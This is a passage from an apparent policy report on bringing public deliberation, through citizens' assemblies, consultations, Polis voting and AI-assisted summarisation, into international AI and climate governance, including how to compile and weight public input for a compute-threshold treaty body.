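The third trial did have government support. Brazil, which presided over the COP30 climate conference in Belém in November 2025, backed a "Citizens' Track" for the climate talks. *COP30 Presidency launches Citizens' Track to bring people's voices into climate decision-making* gives the track's targets as over 100,000 participants in 30 countries in the first cycle and a million people by 2028. The track centred on a new global assembly on food and climate.

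Although the organisers linked this assembly to COP30, it met after the conference ended. Mehr Demokratie's *Climate and food from a global perspective* reports that 105 members deliberated in 14 three-hour online sessions from 17 January to 14 March 2026. The organisers had drawn the places in September 2025, giving slightly more weight to regions that climate change threatens. They paid members for their time, and a local host supported each member, according to Global Citizens' Assembly's *Global assemblies*. Members started from their own experience and the experts' evidence, next compared possible futures, and then considered who would gain or lose from each measure.

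The assembly's 105 members agreed on 22 "calls to action", some of which were much more specific than the 2021 declaration. One would require at least three quarters of farm subsidies to reward sustainable practice. Rich Wilson, one of the organisers, reports in Democracy Without Borders' *How 105 citizens helped shape the world’s food and climate agenda* (2026) that every call had at least 85% support. Support for protecting forests while phasing down industrial animal farming rose by 29 percentage points, or about 30 people, during the discussions.

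Rich Wilson took the shift as proof that people reach that view on their own when they have time and evidence. It could also mean that the evidence was one-sided. A separate evaluation of the speakers and reading material, like the one Curato and colleagues made of the 2021 assembly, would help to distinguish between these explanations.

| Trial | Members | Time | Connection to the talks | Effect on the talks |
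|---|---|---|---|---|
| World Wide Views, 2009 | About 4,000 in 38 countries | One day | Organisers presented results at COP15 | Little |
| Global Assembly, 2021 | 100 from 49 countries and territories | 68 hours | Speaking slots at COP26 side events | Little evidence of any |
| Global Assembly on Food and Climate, 2026 | 105 from over 60 countries | 42 hours | Brazil's support; plans to report to later talks | Still open when the organisers reported |

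According to an event listing for COP30, *People in the Lead*, Brazil would invite the assembly to report back at UN talks in Bonn and at COP31. This is an improvement on a side event, but it does not oblige anyone to respond to what the assembly reports.

### The People's Panel and other trials on AI

In November 2023 the British government hosted the first AI Safety Summit, a meeting mainly for governments, companies and researchers. Connected by Data, a group that campaigns for the public to have a say over data and AI, organised a People's Panel on AI alongside it. The panel is the closest precedent for having ordinary people follow an expert body's work as it happens.

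The panel's members had no particular experience of AI governance. Over four days they watched webcasts from the summit, went to events around it, questioned experts who had taken part, and then wrote recommendations. Tim Davies of Connected by Data argued that the recommendations were nuanced and added depth to the summit's discussions (Davies, in *Consultation Response on UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*). The panel's work suggests that people can learn enough in a few days to ask specialists useful questions. It is much weaker evidence of influence, because the members met the experts at a side event and had no formal role in the summit.

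Davies also described a British consultation on AI in schools that had more effect. In 2025 the Department for Education commissioned teacher-led classroom discussions using shared materials. More than 1,000 students gave their views over six weeks, and many stressed that AI should not replace their relationship with teachers. The department then changed its standards for generative AI in schools. This account also comes from people who promote such exercises, but a plausible reason for the difference is that the department that asked the question also controlled the standards.

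Connected by Data's *Towards a Citizens Track on AI Governance* distinguishes short community conversations, longer and more structured community assemblies, and formal citizens' assemblies. The longer formats need more preparation and more careful recruitment. A treaty body could use short conversations to find out what worries people and a formal assembly to weigh how much risk to accept.

A case book from the University of Sheffield and its partners covers more than 80 participatory processes on AI from the past five years, with over 200,000 participants from more than 95 countries (*Putting People In The Lead of AI Governance at the UN*, University of Sheffield, 2026). Few of these participants had any way to reach the forums where governments discuss AI together.

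### Docking points in the UN Dialogue

A docking point is meant to supply that link. It is a fixed place in an official process where the results of public deliberation must be received and considered. The organisers of the 2021 assembly already spoke of "docking" it to COP26, but they meant an unofficial connection.

On 6 July 2026, the day the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance opened, Davies and three other researchers and campaigners published the white paper *A Citizens Track on AI Governance*, which proposed a Citizens' Track for AI. They called on the organisers of international AI forums to commit to docking points, and asked funders to pay for community assemblies and the institutions that would connect these assemblies to global meetings. They also asked practitioners to develop and share good evidence and materials.

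Davies's earlier submission to the UN is more specific about what could change at the Dialogue:

- Organisers of public deliberations could give input before the UN sets the agenda.
- A transnational assembly on AI could have slots in the main programme, beside the Scientific Panel and other groups.
- The Scientific Panel could examine where evidence on public attitudes is missing.
- Members of assemblies around the world could question experts at the Dialogue by video.
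- A standing office could track how public input had shaped the discussions and report back to the people who gave it.

These steps would get citizens a hearing, and the last would show whether it made any difference, but none would oblige governments to reply. A treaty provision linking the assembly to the treaty process should therefore set a deadline for replies and require governments to give reasons, as an independent public committee would also need.

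So far the UN has hosted events on the idea. The white paper's launch was an official side event of the Dialogue, and supporters held a workshop on next steps at the UN's Geneva headquarters on 8 July. According to Global Network Initiative, the workshop was part of a day of meetings that outside groups organised with a project of the UN human rights office. The Swiss foreign ministry contributed seed funding.

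A side event gives citizens no formal route into the main session, because delegates can skip it and nobody has to bring its conclusions there. CADE's account of the co-chairs' summary lists cooperation with many kinds of stakeholders among the recurring themes, but not a citizens' track. On 31 July the campaign published recommendations for the next Dialogue, with practical steps to support such a track (Citizens' Track on AI), so supporters evidently still had to persuade the UN to adopt one.

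The campaigners' next opportunity is the Dialogue in New York in May 2027. Davies had proposed that the first Dialogue identify questions for the public, and that assemblies in many places discuss them and report back in 2027. The campaign has since begun preparing a toolkit for community assemblies and has scheduled design workshops for September 2026 online, in San Francisco and in Washington. A separate group, the Global Coalition for Inclusive AI, plans deliberative polls in more than 100 countries. These polls compare the opinions of a sample of people before and after they discuss an issue. Campaigners also hope to reach the 2027 AI summit in Geneva.

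A full global assembly on AI would be difficult to complete before May. The food assembly took about six months from drawing places to holding its last session. At that pace, the organisers of an AI assembly would have had to draw places by early November 2026. Community assemblies are more realistic for this Dialogue, and Davies treated slots for a transnational assembly as a long-term goal.

### Framing and technical difficulty

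Members of an assembly can only weigh the options and evidence they hear about, so whoever chooses these has a lot of power. In 2021 the expert committee focused on what governments could do within five years. It set aside arguments for ending economic growth and paid little attention to adapting to a warmer climate, although many members came from countries that need to adapt. The members also discussed these two subjects rarely or not at all. Nobody argued that climate change was not real, even though 32 members had said beforehand that they did not see it as a global crisis.

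Curato and colleagues thought the committee's framing partly explained these gaps. The members' idea of their role may also have contributed, since many saw the assembly as a classroom, with the facilitator as teacher, and did not expect to challenge the experts. The same could easily happen with AI. Experts who want to keep building larger models might ask how quickly a computing limit should rise, whereas those who fear such models would ask whether it should rise at all.

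DemocracyNext's *Public deliberation can’t be an afterthought in AI governance* warns that an organisation may mostly be seeking legitimacy when it commissions an assembly to oversee it. AI companies should therefore not pay for an assembly on what limits they should face. A treaty body could have specialists from opposing sides write the assembly's evidence together and record where they disagree. Assembly members should be able to call their own witnesses, question them live and add to the options under consideration, including a complete ban.

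Technical difficulty is a serious objection to having assembly members decide how dangerous a model is, because they would need to judge evaluations that specialists dispute. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* argues that the right role for an assembly depends partly on separating the different tasks that people call AI governance. One member of the 2021 expert committee made a similar distinction, saying that citizens could not write detailed policy but "can provide moral guidance".

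For a threshold, this means asking the assembly only how much risk is acceptable. The 2021 global assembly on climate change gives some grounds for confidence. Its members, including people with little schooling, came to understand climate change better and felt more able to discuss it. But they learned more than they debated, and a question about acceptable risk needs debate. Experts should therefore join the small groups, as Curato and colleagues recommended, so that members can question the experts' answers.

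Recruiting a representative range of attitudes would be harder for an assembly on AI risk than for one on climate. The organisers of the 2021 assembly tried to select members whose attitudes to climate change matched the world's, but many members felt they knew too little to answer the recruitment question meaningfully. A question about catastrophic risk from AI would mean even less to someone who has never used AI. Recruiters might do better to match people on questions they can readily answer, such as whether they use AI and whether it affects their work.

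### Slowness

Noema's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* argues against waiting, although its author favours public deliberation. The essay says that with a few years to spare, the right approach would be to meet in person in as many countries as possible and then hold a global citizens' assembly, but that "we may not have that much time."

An assembly that takes six months is too slow to set a threshold that experts revise every two months, but not too slow to advise on acceptable risk every few years. The experts could then recalculate the threshold as often as needed and explain each time how it fits the assembly's advice. Organisers could also keep former members on call. These members would already know the subject and one another, so a few days of discussion might be enough for a new question.

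Shortening preparation can make participation less equal, however. In 2021 the organisers had so little time to prepare that they relied on long texts, which were easier to translate than videos or pictures but suited educated members best. Power cuts and poor internet connections also kept some people from participating fully. A rushed assembly could have a representative mix of members and still be dominated by those who read well and have fast internet.

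### AI localism

The most fundamental criticism comes from two advocates of citizens' assemblies. Shortly before the Paris AI summit of February 2025, Stefaan Verhulst and Claudia Chwalisz argued in *The Case for Local and Regional Public Engagement in Governing Artificial Intelligence* against putting large sums into a single global assembly on AI. Verhulst co-founded the GovLab, a research group on public participation, and Chwalisz founded DemocracyNext, which helps set up permanent assemblies.

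Their main objection was that there is "no public authority with teeth" at the global level, so nobody could carry out the recommendations. They also thought that worldwide discussions lead to vague results. The 2021 declaration, for example, contained seven broad one-sentence statements, and they saw no concrete effect beyond a worthwhile experience for the members. On climate policy, the evaluation by Curato and colleagues largely supports them.

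Verhulst and Chwalisz instead proposed "AI localism", or governing AI close to the people it affects, of which the GovLab had collected 153 examples. People know how AI is used in their own schools and hospitals, they are more likely to trust a process they can see, and their values may differ from those of people elsewhere. A city or university can also act on an assembly's recommendations. For larger questions, they suggested assemblies on EU policy, either one EU-wide or a series of national ones addressing the same question.

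National citizens' assemblies in Ireland and France support the point about authority because each country had a government that could act on their advice. Ireland used its assemblies to break political deadlocks over same-sex marriage and abortion, and France has put several of its climate assembly's 149 proposals into law, according to Democracy Without Borders.

Localism is probably the better approach for an AI system in a hospital, but it works less well for a danger that crosses borders. A city cannot stop a company on another continent from training a model, even though the city's residents may be in as much danger as the company's neighbours. If only the countries with large AI companies held assemblies, most of the people exposed to the risk would have no part in deciding how much of it to accept.

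A treaty would also supply much of the authority that Verhulst and Chwalisz found missing, because its council could adopt a threshold that member states would have to enforce. Lack of authority is therefore a much stronger objection to an assembly attached to the UN Dialogue, which cannot bind anyone, than to one attached to a treaty body. The treaty body might still ignore the assembly's advice, but it would have the power to act on it.

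Treaty negotiators could use both local and global assemblies. Verhulst and Chwalisz themselves wanted local and global governance to work together. Local assemblies could discuss the same question about acceptable risk, with the same evidence and in their own languages, while a global assembly considered the conflicts between regions. A country of ten million people would have only about a one-in-eight chance of having a member in the global assembly, but its people could still take part locally.

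## Compiling many views into one report

Comment periods, hearings and assemblies produce far more material than an expert body can read, so someone has to condense thousands of submissions, event notes and survey answers into a usable report. Whoever does this has to decide which remarks make the same point, how much weight to give each one and what to leave out. These decisions can change what the experts believe the public thinks.

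### Surveys and open submissions

In a representative survey, researchers choose people at random and ask them all the same questions. From 1,000 answers, they can estimate how common a view is, with a margin of error of about three percentage points. The experts may find a new argument in open submissions, but these come only from people who decided to write, so the experts cannot tell how many people agree with it.

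Collecting more submissions doesn't solve this. Suppose 20% of the public thinks a proposed computing threshold is too loose, and these people are ten times as likely as everyone else to write in. Their share of the submissions will be about

(0.2 × 10) / (0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 1) ≈ 0.71

whether 1,000 people write or a million. Officials who counted submissions as votes would report that 71% of the public wanted a stricter limit, when 80% did not.

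Jean-Claude Juncker, president of the European Commission, made this mistake in 2018, after the Commission asked the public whether to stop changing the clocks twice a year. About 4.6 million people replied, a record for the Commission, and 84% wanted to stop, according to the European Commission's *Public Consultation on EU Summertime Arrangements* (2018). Juncker told German television, "People want this, we're doing this," as quoted in BloombergQuint's *Europe Should Be on Summertime Forever, EU Commission Says* (2018). The Commission proposed a law less than four weeks after the consultation closed.

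But 70% of the replies came from Germany, which has about a sixth of the EU's population. Almost 4% of Germans replied, compared with less than 1% of people in most member states. In Greece and Cyprus, small majorities of the citizens who replied wanted to keep the clock changes. The Commission's staff warned in their report that consultations, unlike surveys, are not statistically representative.

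Surveys have a different weakness because people can only answer the questions that researchers thought to ask. A treaty body's staff could therefore first look for arguments in the submissions and then survey a random sample of people about the main ones.

The number of submissions still belongs in the report as a fact about who took part. *Managing Mass, Computer-Generated, and Falsely Attributed Comments* (2021), a set of recommendations from ACUS, a US body that advises agencies on procedure, says agencies should include identical comments in any total they report and, if they can, state separately how many were identical. It takes no position on how much weight these numbers deserve. *The nature of public consultation*, from the Welsh health authority Hywel Dda University Health Board, says reports should also present contrary views robustly so that decision-makers can consider them.

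### Coding submissions by theme

Government analysts usually process submissions by hand, and *Consult Evaluation* (Makinson, Lowe and colleagues, 2025) describes the steps. The analysts read some of the responses and list the themes that recur. They then train a team to read every response and mark which of those themes it contains. The team might mark a submission on a computing threshold with "danger to future generations" and "distrust of company tests". Finally, they count how often each theme appears.

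Two people can reasonably label the same text differently, so at least two should code a sample independently. The plain percentage of agreement can look better than it is. Suppose each coder finds the theme of future generations in 10% of submissions, and they agree on 90% of all submissions. Chance alone would produce agreement on 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 82%. A common measure, Cohen's kappa, removes this chance agreement:

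(0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.44

The coders have achieved less than half of the possible agreement beyond chance, so they should probably clarify the theme's definition before continuing.

Makinson and colleagues used another measure, the F1 score, to test Consult, an AI tool that their own unit in the British government had built. For each response,

F1 = 2 × shared labels / (labels from the tool + labels from the reviewer)

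If the tool finds themes A and B and the reviewer finds A, B and C, the score is 0.8. In a test on a live Scottish consultation about non-surgical cosmetic procedures, the average score was 0.76, and reviewers left the tool's labels unchanged for 60% of responses. In an earlier test, two human reviewers scored 0.81 against each other and chose exactly the same labels 62% of the time.

The tool therefore came close to human consistency, although the Scottish reviewers saw its labels before choosing their own, which probably raised the agreement. It was weakest at spotting themes missing from the list. It used the label "Other" 47 times, while the reviewers used it 793 times. The reviewers sometimes used it by mistake or to mark negative remarks, but in other cases they used it to mark new themes.

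This weakness is serious for a treaty body because unexpected arguments are the main reason to invite submissions. When reviewers added the label "Other", they removed "No Reason Given" about a third of the time. Staff should therefore read the responses that a tool has marked as giving no reason.

### Grouping people by how they vote

Polis, an open-source online tool, reduces the need for coding because participants vote on short statements. Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021), in *Polis*, who include its developers, explain how it works:

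1. The organisers post some statements on a subject. Participants see one at a time and choose agree, disagree or pass. They can also add statements for others to vote on.
2. The software puts the votes in a matrix with a row for each participant and a column for each statement. Agree counts as 1, disagree as −1 and pass as 0. The average vote on a statement fills the gaps for people who did not see it. People with fewer than seven votes drop out of the analysis.
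3. A standard technique called principal component analysis finds the two directions in which participants differ most and gives each person a position on a flat map.
4. A clustering algorithm divides the people on the map into two to five groups, choosing the number that best separates them.

In 2015, organisers in Taiwan used Polis to discuss how to regulate the ride-hailing company Uber. After moderation and the seven-vote rule, 1,238 participants and 98 statements remained. Participants fell into two groups, one for Uber and one against it, but both supported fair regulation and liability insurance for drivers. Officials would have missed this agreement if they had only asked whether people liked Uber. The map was a rough guide because its two axes captured only about 28% of the variation in votes.

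Polis can rank statements by "group-informed consensus", which Small and colleagues call group-aware consensus. For each group, the software estimates the share of people who agree:

P = (agreements + 1) / (votes + 2)

It then multiplies the values of P for all the groups. The added 1 and 2 pull the estimate towards one half when there are few votes. If three people in a group vote and all agree, P is 0.8 instead of 1.

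Suppose group X has 900 people, group Y has 100, and everyone votes on two statements:

| Statement | Agree in X | Agree in Y | Agree overall | Group-informed consensus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 855 of 900 | 10 of 100 | 86.5% | 856/902 × 11/102 ≈ 0.10 |
| B | 630 of 900 | 70 of 100 | 70% | 631/902 × 71/102 ≈ 0.49 |

Statement A is more popular, but B ranks far higher. The overall percentage counts each person equally, so X easily outvotes Y. The product weights the groups equally instead, and one more agreement in Y raises P about nine times as much as one more in X. A's score can't rise above 0.11, even if everyone in X agrees, because its P in group Y is only 0.11.

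Small and colleagues chose the product to protect minorities from the majority. That protection is valuable if A would expose group Y to a danger for the benefit of group X. In that case, the experts should know that nine in ten people in Y do not agree, which the figure of 86.5% does not show.

The same ranking is undesirable if the people in Y have a stake in the decision. Suppose they work for AI companies, and A is the rule that companies should not judge the safety of their own models. One-tenth of the participants could then push A far down the list even though it is widely supported. B might be a statement too vague to be much help in setting a threshold, such as that AI should benefit everyone. Agreement on separate statements also doesn't settle trade-offs, because the same people may support both a lower computing limit and faster medical research without saying which they would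 give up.

### How much the groups depend on the software

The ranking also depends on how the software draws the groups. If all 1,000 people formed a single group, A would win by 0.86 to 0.70. Scores fall as the number of groups rises. A statement with 70% support in every group scores about 0.49 with two groups but 0.17 with five, so a report should not compare scores from different Polis exercises.

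*It Takes Three to Converse* (Gelauff, 2026) examined 119 of these exercises and found that the number of groups is less certain than reports usually suggest. Polis starts each calculation from the previous one, so the order in which votes arrive can affect the result. In 112 cases, Gelauff recalculated the groups from the final votes alone and got the same number of groups in only 70. The new number was not necessarily more correct, but a finding that "the public is divided into two camps" may depend on a technical choice. The software also looks for at least two groups, even when people largely agree.

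Results from small exercises are especially unreliable. *Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms* (2025) describes a 2024 exercise in Taiwan in which 104 people voted on AI regulation through Polis. The resulting report identified five opinion groups, with an average of about 21 people in each. The organisers used the results to guide a workshop, which is a more suitable use of such a small sample than estimating public opinion.

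Organisers also influence the result. In the exercises Gelauff studied, they typically wrote 23 statements before opening the vote and could reject statements that participants added. Where new statements kept arriving, the typical participant voted on 15% of those available. The software gives priority to statements that have already won agreement. After ten votes, other things equal, a statement that everyone supported gets 121 times the priority of one that everyone opposed. A statement of an unpopular view, such as that a high risk of catastrophe is acceptable, could therefore disappear before the people who hold that view arrive.

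Gelauff advised organisers to decide in advance which statements to admit and to analyse the votes again afterwards. If a statement ranks high under every plausible grouping, the experts can put more trust in it. They could also use a simpler score from *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (2023), the lowest level of agreement in any group. In the example above, A would score 10% and B 70%. This score is easier to explain and doesn't shrink just because there are more groups, but a small group can still lower a statement's score. It is safest to print the overall percentage and each group's percentage beside any combined score.

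### Language models as summarisers

Language models can write a summary from people's own words. The best-known early experiment was Tessler and colleagues' 2024 "Habermas Machine", named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. As *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) explains, one model drafted group statements from participants' opinions, and another predicted how strongly each participant would endorse them. Participants criticised the draft, and the system revised it. Participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators about 56% of the time, modestly above the 50% that would mean no preference.

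The experiment showed that a model could write statements that people with different opinions would accept, which is a different task from reporting what they think. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) defines the common ground that the system looks for as propositions people accept for the purposes of a conversation, without necessarily believing them deeply. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* cites the critic Volpe, who objected that Habermas himself never wanted discussion to be steered towards consensus. An expert body that read only the agreed statement might not learn why some people still found the risk unacceptable.

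Later research has tested models on larger sets of opinions. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) collected 3,000 opinions from Americans on ten questions and had 18 models summarise them. The researchers had people rate 750 summaries and used the ratings to train an automatic judge, which scored how well a summary represented each opinion. Quality improved as the number of opinions rose to about 100, then levelled off.

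The researchers collected 1,000 opinions on each of two of the questions and asked people whether they thought their view differed from that of most Americans. Summaries represented people who said yes less well than those who said no. The gap was up to 0.08 on a question about tariffs and about 0.02 on one about how AI changes people's lives. Randomly chosen groups differed by no more than 0.002, so group size alone does not explain the result. The automatic judge matched human ratings only moderately (a correlation of about 0.48), and newer models may do better, but the gap appeared across all the models tested.

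The researchers also used software to find opinions with unusual content, and most models represented these less well too. Fewer than 10% of the people in either minority were in both. Many who felt alone in their view had written something fairly common, and some who made a rare argument did not know it was rare. Staff checking a summary for missing minorities should therefore look for unusual arguments and also ask participants whether they feel left out.

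A summary can also report accurately who supports a proposal and still distort their reasons. *When Models Disagree* (Najera, Moon and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on 1,260 comments about a US rule on which foods certain shops must stock. Each model correctly identified support or opposition in more than 90% of a test sample. But when the models could name the main argument freely, all four chose the same theme for only 1.4% of comments. With a fixed list of themes from human experts, all four agreed on 29.9%, but their accuracy in identifying themes ranged from 41% to 70%.

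Najera and colleagues argued that the fixed list hid disagreement about what the comments meant without resolving it. They recommended running several models and having people read the comments that the models classify differently. A treaty body could do this at little cost, and it would direct staff time to the submissions hardest to classify.

### Instructions that decide whose views count

The instructions for a summarising model can contain political choices. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) includes a prompt for writing a single consensus view, "respecting the decision of the majority". The model must label each opinion as agreement, disagreement or unclear and then apply a fixed rule. If exactly half of the people agree and fewer than half disagree, the result is "disagree". With 50 people for a proposal, 40 against and 10 unclear, the summary would have to oppose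 the proposal, and few readers would guess from the text that half of the people had supported it.

*WARP* (2026), by contrast, includes a prompt telling an AI judge that a summary is misleading if it gives a 10% minority the same weight as a 70% majority. That is sensible when a survey has measured those shares. With open submissions, nobody knows the true shares, so weighting the summary by the number of submissions would repeat the mistake of treating them as votes. The report should cover each distinct argument in the submissions and use the survey results to show how common each view is.

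Several techniques can reduce omissions. *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation* (2026) proposes combining people's beliefs in a structured form before a model writes prose. Staff could then compare the text with the list of beliefs behind it. *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (2025) found that summarising in stages reduces effects such as models' tendency to neglect the middle of a long input. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* found that input order had no meaningful effect, perhaps because its inputs were separate short opinions and not long debates. Staff can easily check whether order matters by shuffling the submissions and running the summary again.

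A treaty body could also select a set of participants' original statements instead of rewriting them. Under one standard that *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* (2026) discusses, each selected opinion should represent about the same number of participants. *Explanation Systems for Approval-Based Multiwinner Voting* (2026) describes an unbalanced selection, in which an older automatic method that did not use a language model chose ten statements from a public discussion. None were about infrastructure and transport, the subject of 21% of all the statements, and three were about education and youth, the subject of 9%. Tools from voting theory detected the imbalance, so a treaty body could run the same kind of check before publishing a summary.

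### Weighting by person or by country

Whoever compiles the results of a worldwide survey also has to decide how much each answer counts. Suppose 40% of people in a country of 100 million want a lower threshold, as do 70% in each of two countries of 10 million. If every person counts equally, support is 54 million out of 120 million, or 45%. If every country counts equally, support is 60%, so the choice of weighting determines whether the report shows a majority in favor of the change.

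Weighting by person is better for the question of how much risk is acceptable, because a worldwide catastrophe would threaten everyone. Under equal weights for countries, each resident of the smaller countries would count ten times as much as a resident of the large one. Country results are still useful for other purposes, because governments have one vote each in most conferences of the parties and a world average can hide strong opposition in a small country that faces an unusual danger. The report should therefore give the result by person first, with the figures for each country or region beside it.

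Weights also make a survey less precise. Suppose 900 of 1,000 respondents live in regions with half of the world's population, and only 100 live in the other half. To balance them, each of the 900 gets a weight of about 0.56 and each of the 100 a weight of 5. A standard formula gives the number of equally weighted answers that would be as precise:

(sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights) = 1,000² / 2,778 ≈ 360

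The margin of error grows from about three points to five. The remedy is to interview more people in the neglected regions.

Weighting cannot make open submissions representative of the public. In the clock-change consultation, the Commission could have weighted German responses to match Germany's share of the population, but the 4% of Germans who replied would still not have been typical of the rest.

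### Reporting dissent

Averages can be particularly misleading for acceptable risk. Suppose 99 people would accept a yearly chance of catastrophe of one in a million, and one person would accept one in a hundred. The average is about one in 10,000, a hundred times the risk that almost everyone accepted. The median, the middle answer when all are ranked in order, is one in a million. A report should give the median and the full spread of answers, including the share who would accept no added risk at all.

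The experts also need to know the reasons behind a minority view. New evidence might persuade someone who thinks the experts have underestimated the danger, but not someone who accepts their estimate and finds the risk unfair. The report should therefore keep the two objections separate.

Whoever compiles the report should state the strongest argument for each minority position and ask some of the people who hold it to check the wording. Dissenters who still find the text unfair could add a short statement of their own. A factual warning should go straight to the experts even if only one person raised it, since a single engineer may have noticed a flaw in the way the treaty measures computation.

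### The minimum a report should disclose

There are precedents for most of what readers would need to check a report. The European Commission published the clock-change replies without names, together with results by country and its method for removing duplicates. The British government has published an official transparency record for its AI tool, DSIT's *Consult*, which describes what the tool does and who is responsible for it. A treaty body should publish at least the following with every report:

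- **Origin:** who commissioned, paid for and edited the report, and whether officials asked for changes.
- **Participants:** how the organisers invited people, how many took part from each region, and which groups are missing.
- **Survey results:** the exact questions, the response rate and the margin of error, in a separate part from the submissions.
- **Submissions:** how many arrived, how many were identical, and how many staff excluded as fake or for other reasons.
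- **Coding:** the list of themes, the level of agreement between coders, and what they put under "Other".
- **Votes on statements:** who wrote the opening statements, which ones moderators rejected, the results in each group, and whether the ranking changes with a different number of groups.
- **AI tools:** the models and versions, the full prompts, the error rate in a sample that people checked, and the views that the first draft left out.
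- **Weights:** the formula, and the results with and without it.
- **Dissent:** the main minority positions and any statements from the people who hold them.
- **Data:** the submissions and votes without names, except where publication could expose someone to punishment, with a note on what is missing.

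## Whether an urgent decision should wait for public comment

Holding hearings, running an assembly and compiling an honest report take months, and some decisions may not allow that much time. Suppose a company finds a training method that cuts the computation needed for a given capability to a seventh, as the transformer did. A treaty's experts conclude that the limit of 10²⁴ FLOP now permits dangerous models, and they draft a lower one. They can publish the draft for eight weeks of comment or apply the new limit today. Wilson exempted urgent decisions from comment in the 2013 plan, but did not explain how to weigh the danger of waiting against the value of the comments.

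### What comments can add

Experts who write a rule in a hurry make mistakes that outsiders can catch. Scher and colleagues warn that new methods could make much better use of fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) or inference (the computation a model uses to produce answers). If a draft rule limited only the computation used in the initial training run, a developer could stay under the limit and add the forbidden capability afterwards. An engineer at a rival company would probably notice this gap and would have good reason to report it.

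Publishing a draft also exposes hidden conflicts of interest. A new limit might stop one company's next model but spare a competitor that has already trained its own. If the expert who proposed the limit used to work for that competitor, journalists and other companies are more likely than the expert's colleagues to point this out, but they can do so only if they see the draft.

How much risk to accept is a question of values even when time is short. Chesterman and Hall, who were both involved in the UN's advisory body on AI, wrote in *We can’t wait for an AI crisis before taking action* (2026) that scientists "cannot be asked to resolve distributional and political questions alone". They also argued that civil society should not be included only to endorse decisions already made. Their argument is a serious objection to deciding first and consulting later. By the time comments on a new limit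 arrive, companies have cancelled training runs and governments have defended the limit in public, so officials have strong reasons not to reverse it.

Finally, consultation may improve compliance. A treaty body depends on governments to enforce its limits, and governments need companies and voters to accept those limits. Davies warned the UN that both the use of AI and its governance risk a public backlash if the people affected have no real part in decisions.

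### What waiting can cost

While people comment, developers can keep training under the old limit. They can also hurry, because the published draft shows what it will forbid and roughly when. By Scher and colleagues' figures, 16 H100 chips would need two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. If the work divides evenly among chips, about 210 could do it during an eight-week comment period. Those chips would cost roughly $6.5 million at 2025 prices, which a large AI company can easily afford. A company with 10,000 chips could finish such a run every 28 hours, or nearly 50 runs before the comment period closed.

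The treaty could prevent a rush to start training runs before a proposed limit takes effect. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, every run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP needs approval, so officials could stop approving runs that the limit would forbid. But this would in effect impose the limit before anyone had commented on it.

A model trained during the wait can also make the treaty harder to enforce. Scher and colleagues point out that a ban on training is no longer enough once someone has trained a model that could cause a catastrophe when used. Governments would then have to control how people run the model, which requires more invasive measures. If the model could do much of AI research itself, it might also speed up the discovery of methods that need less computation, which would make the limit outdated even sooner.

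The public may not have the facts it needs to correct the experts. If the experts keep the new method secret, outsiders cannot check whether it saves six-sevenths of the computation. They can still give their views on acceptable risk, but the treaty body could have asked for those before the decision became urgent. If a citizens' assembly advised on acceptable risk last year, another eight weeks of comments would add much less. The argument from values is therefore strongest against a treaty body that has never consulted the public.

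Chesterman and Hall were concerned about inclusion but also argued for speed. They wrote that building guardrails before a disaster is almost always cheaper than repairing the damage later, and that waiting for unanimity would mean paralysis. However, they were arguing for a new international AI agency, not for skipping public comment on its decisions.

### Whether being heard makes people accept decisions

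Political scientists have used survey experiments to test parts of the claim about acceptance. They measure legitimacy, meaning people's belief that an organisation uses its authority properly. *Institutional sources of legitimacy for international organisations* (Dellmuth, Scholte and Tallberg, 2019) studies legitimacy because an organisation that people see as legitimate may find it easier to raise money, make decisions and secure compliance.

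Bernauer and Gampfer (2013), in *Effects of civil society involvement on popular legitimacy of global environmental governance*, studied climate negotiations. They recruited a large international sample through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Gampfer (2013), in *More Democratic Legitimacy through Civil Society Involvement in the UNFCCC Negotiations?*, describes their three experiments:

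1. Participants filled five places on their country's delegation. Most divided the places about evenly between government and civil society. It made no difference whether the researchers had first told them that negotiations should be transparent and representative, told them that negotiations should be effective, or told them nothing.
2. One group saw a delegation of government officials, and another saw one that also included an environmental group, a scientific institution and a business association. The two groups gave almost the same ratings for transparency, representation and the ability to reach a good agreement.
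3. Participants rated one of these two delegations and then learned that it would change the following year. Ratings fell dramatically when civil society was about to lose its places and rose substantially when it was about to gain them.

*Could More Civil Society Involvement Increase Public Support for Climate Policy-Making?* extended this research to 932 people in China. The project's final report on CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects, summarises the surveys in India, the United States and China (CORDIS, *Final Report Summary*). Including civil society did not in itself appear to raise legitimacy, but changing existing practice shifted opinion considerably.

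People may therefore resent losing a comment period they had much more than going without one they never expected. If so, a treaty should state from the start which decisions can skip comment, because people would see an exception that officials invent during a crisis as a broken promise. The third experiment may exaggerate the effect, however, because its participants saw the two arrangements one after the other. This drew attention to the difference and may have hinted at the answer the researchers expected.

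Dellmuth and colleagues compared how openness and speed affect people's confidence in international organisations. In 2016 the polling company YouGov interviewed about 5,700 people in Germany, the Philippines, South Africa and the United States. Some read one sentence about an international organisation, for example that it held its meetings in public or that it responded on time, while a control group read none. About 820 people read each sentence. Everyone then rated their confidence in the organisation from 0 to 10.

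In *Communication about Authority and Purpose*, Dellmuth and Tallberg (2023) surveyed 2,044 Germans and 2,048 Americans in May 2019. Each respondent saw four pairs of invented organisations and rated their confidence in them from 1 to 9. Dellmuth and Tallberg randomly varied several features of the organisations at once, so they could estimate the effect of each feature separately.

| Experiment | Comparison | Change in average confidence |
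|---|---|---|
| Dellmuth and colleagues, scale 0–10 | Meetings are public, against no information | +0.425 |
| | It responds on time, against no information | +0.460 |
| | All countries have an equal say, against no information | +0.256 |
| | Its actions are effective, against no information | +0.368 |
| Dellmuth and Tallberg, scale 1–9 | Citizens have a say, against only powerful countries | +0.554 in the US, +0.634 in Germany |
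| | Information on decision-making is public, against confidential | +0.457 in both |
| | It solves most important problems, against few | +0.293 in the US, +0.393 in Germany |
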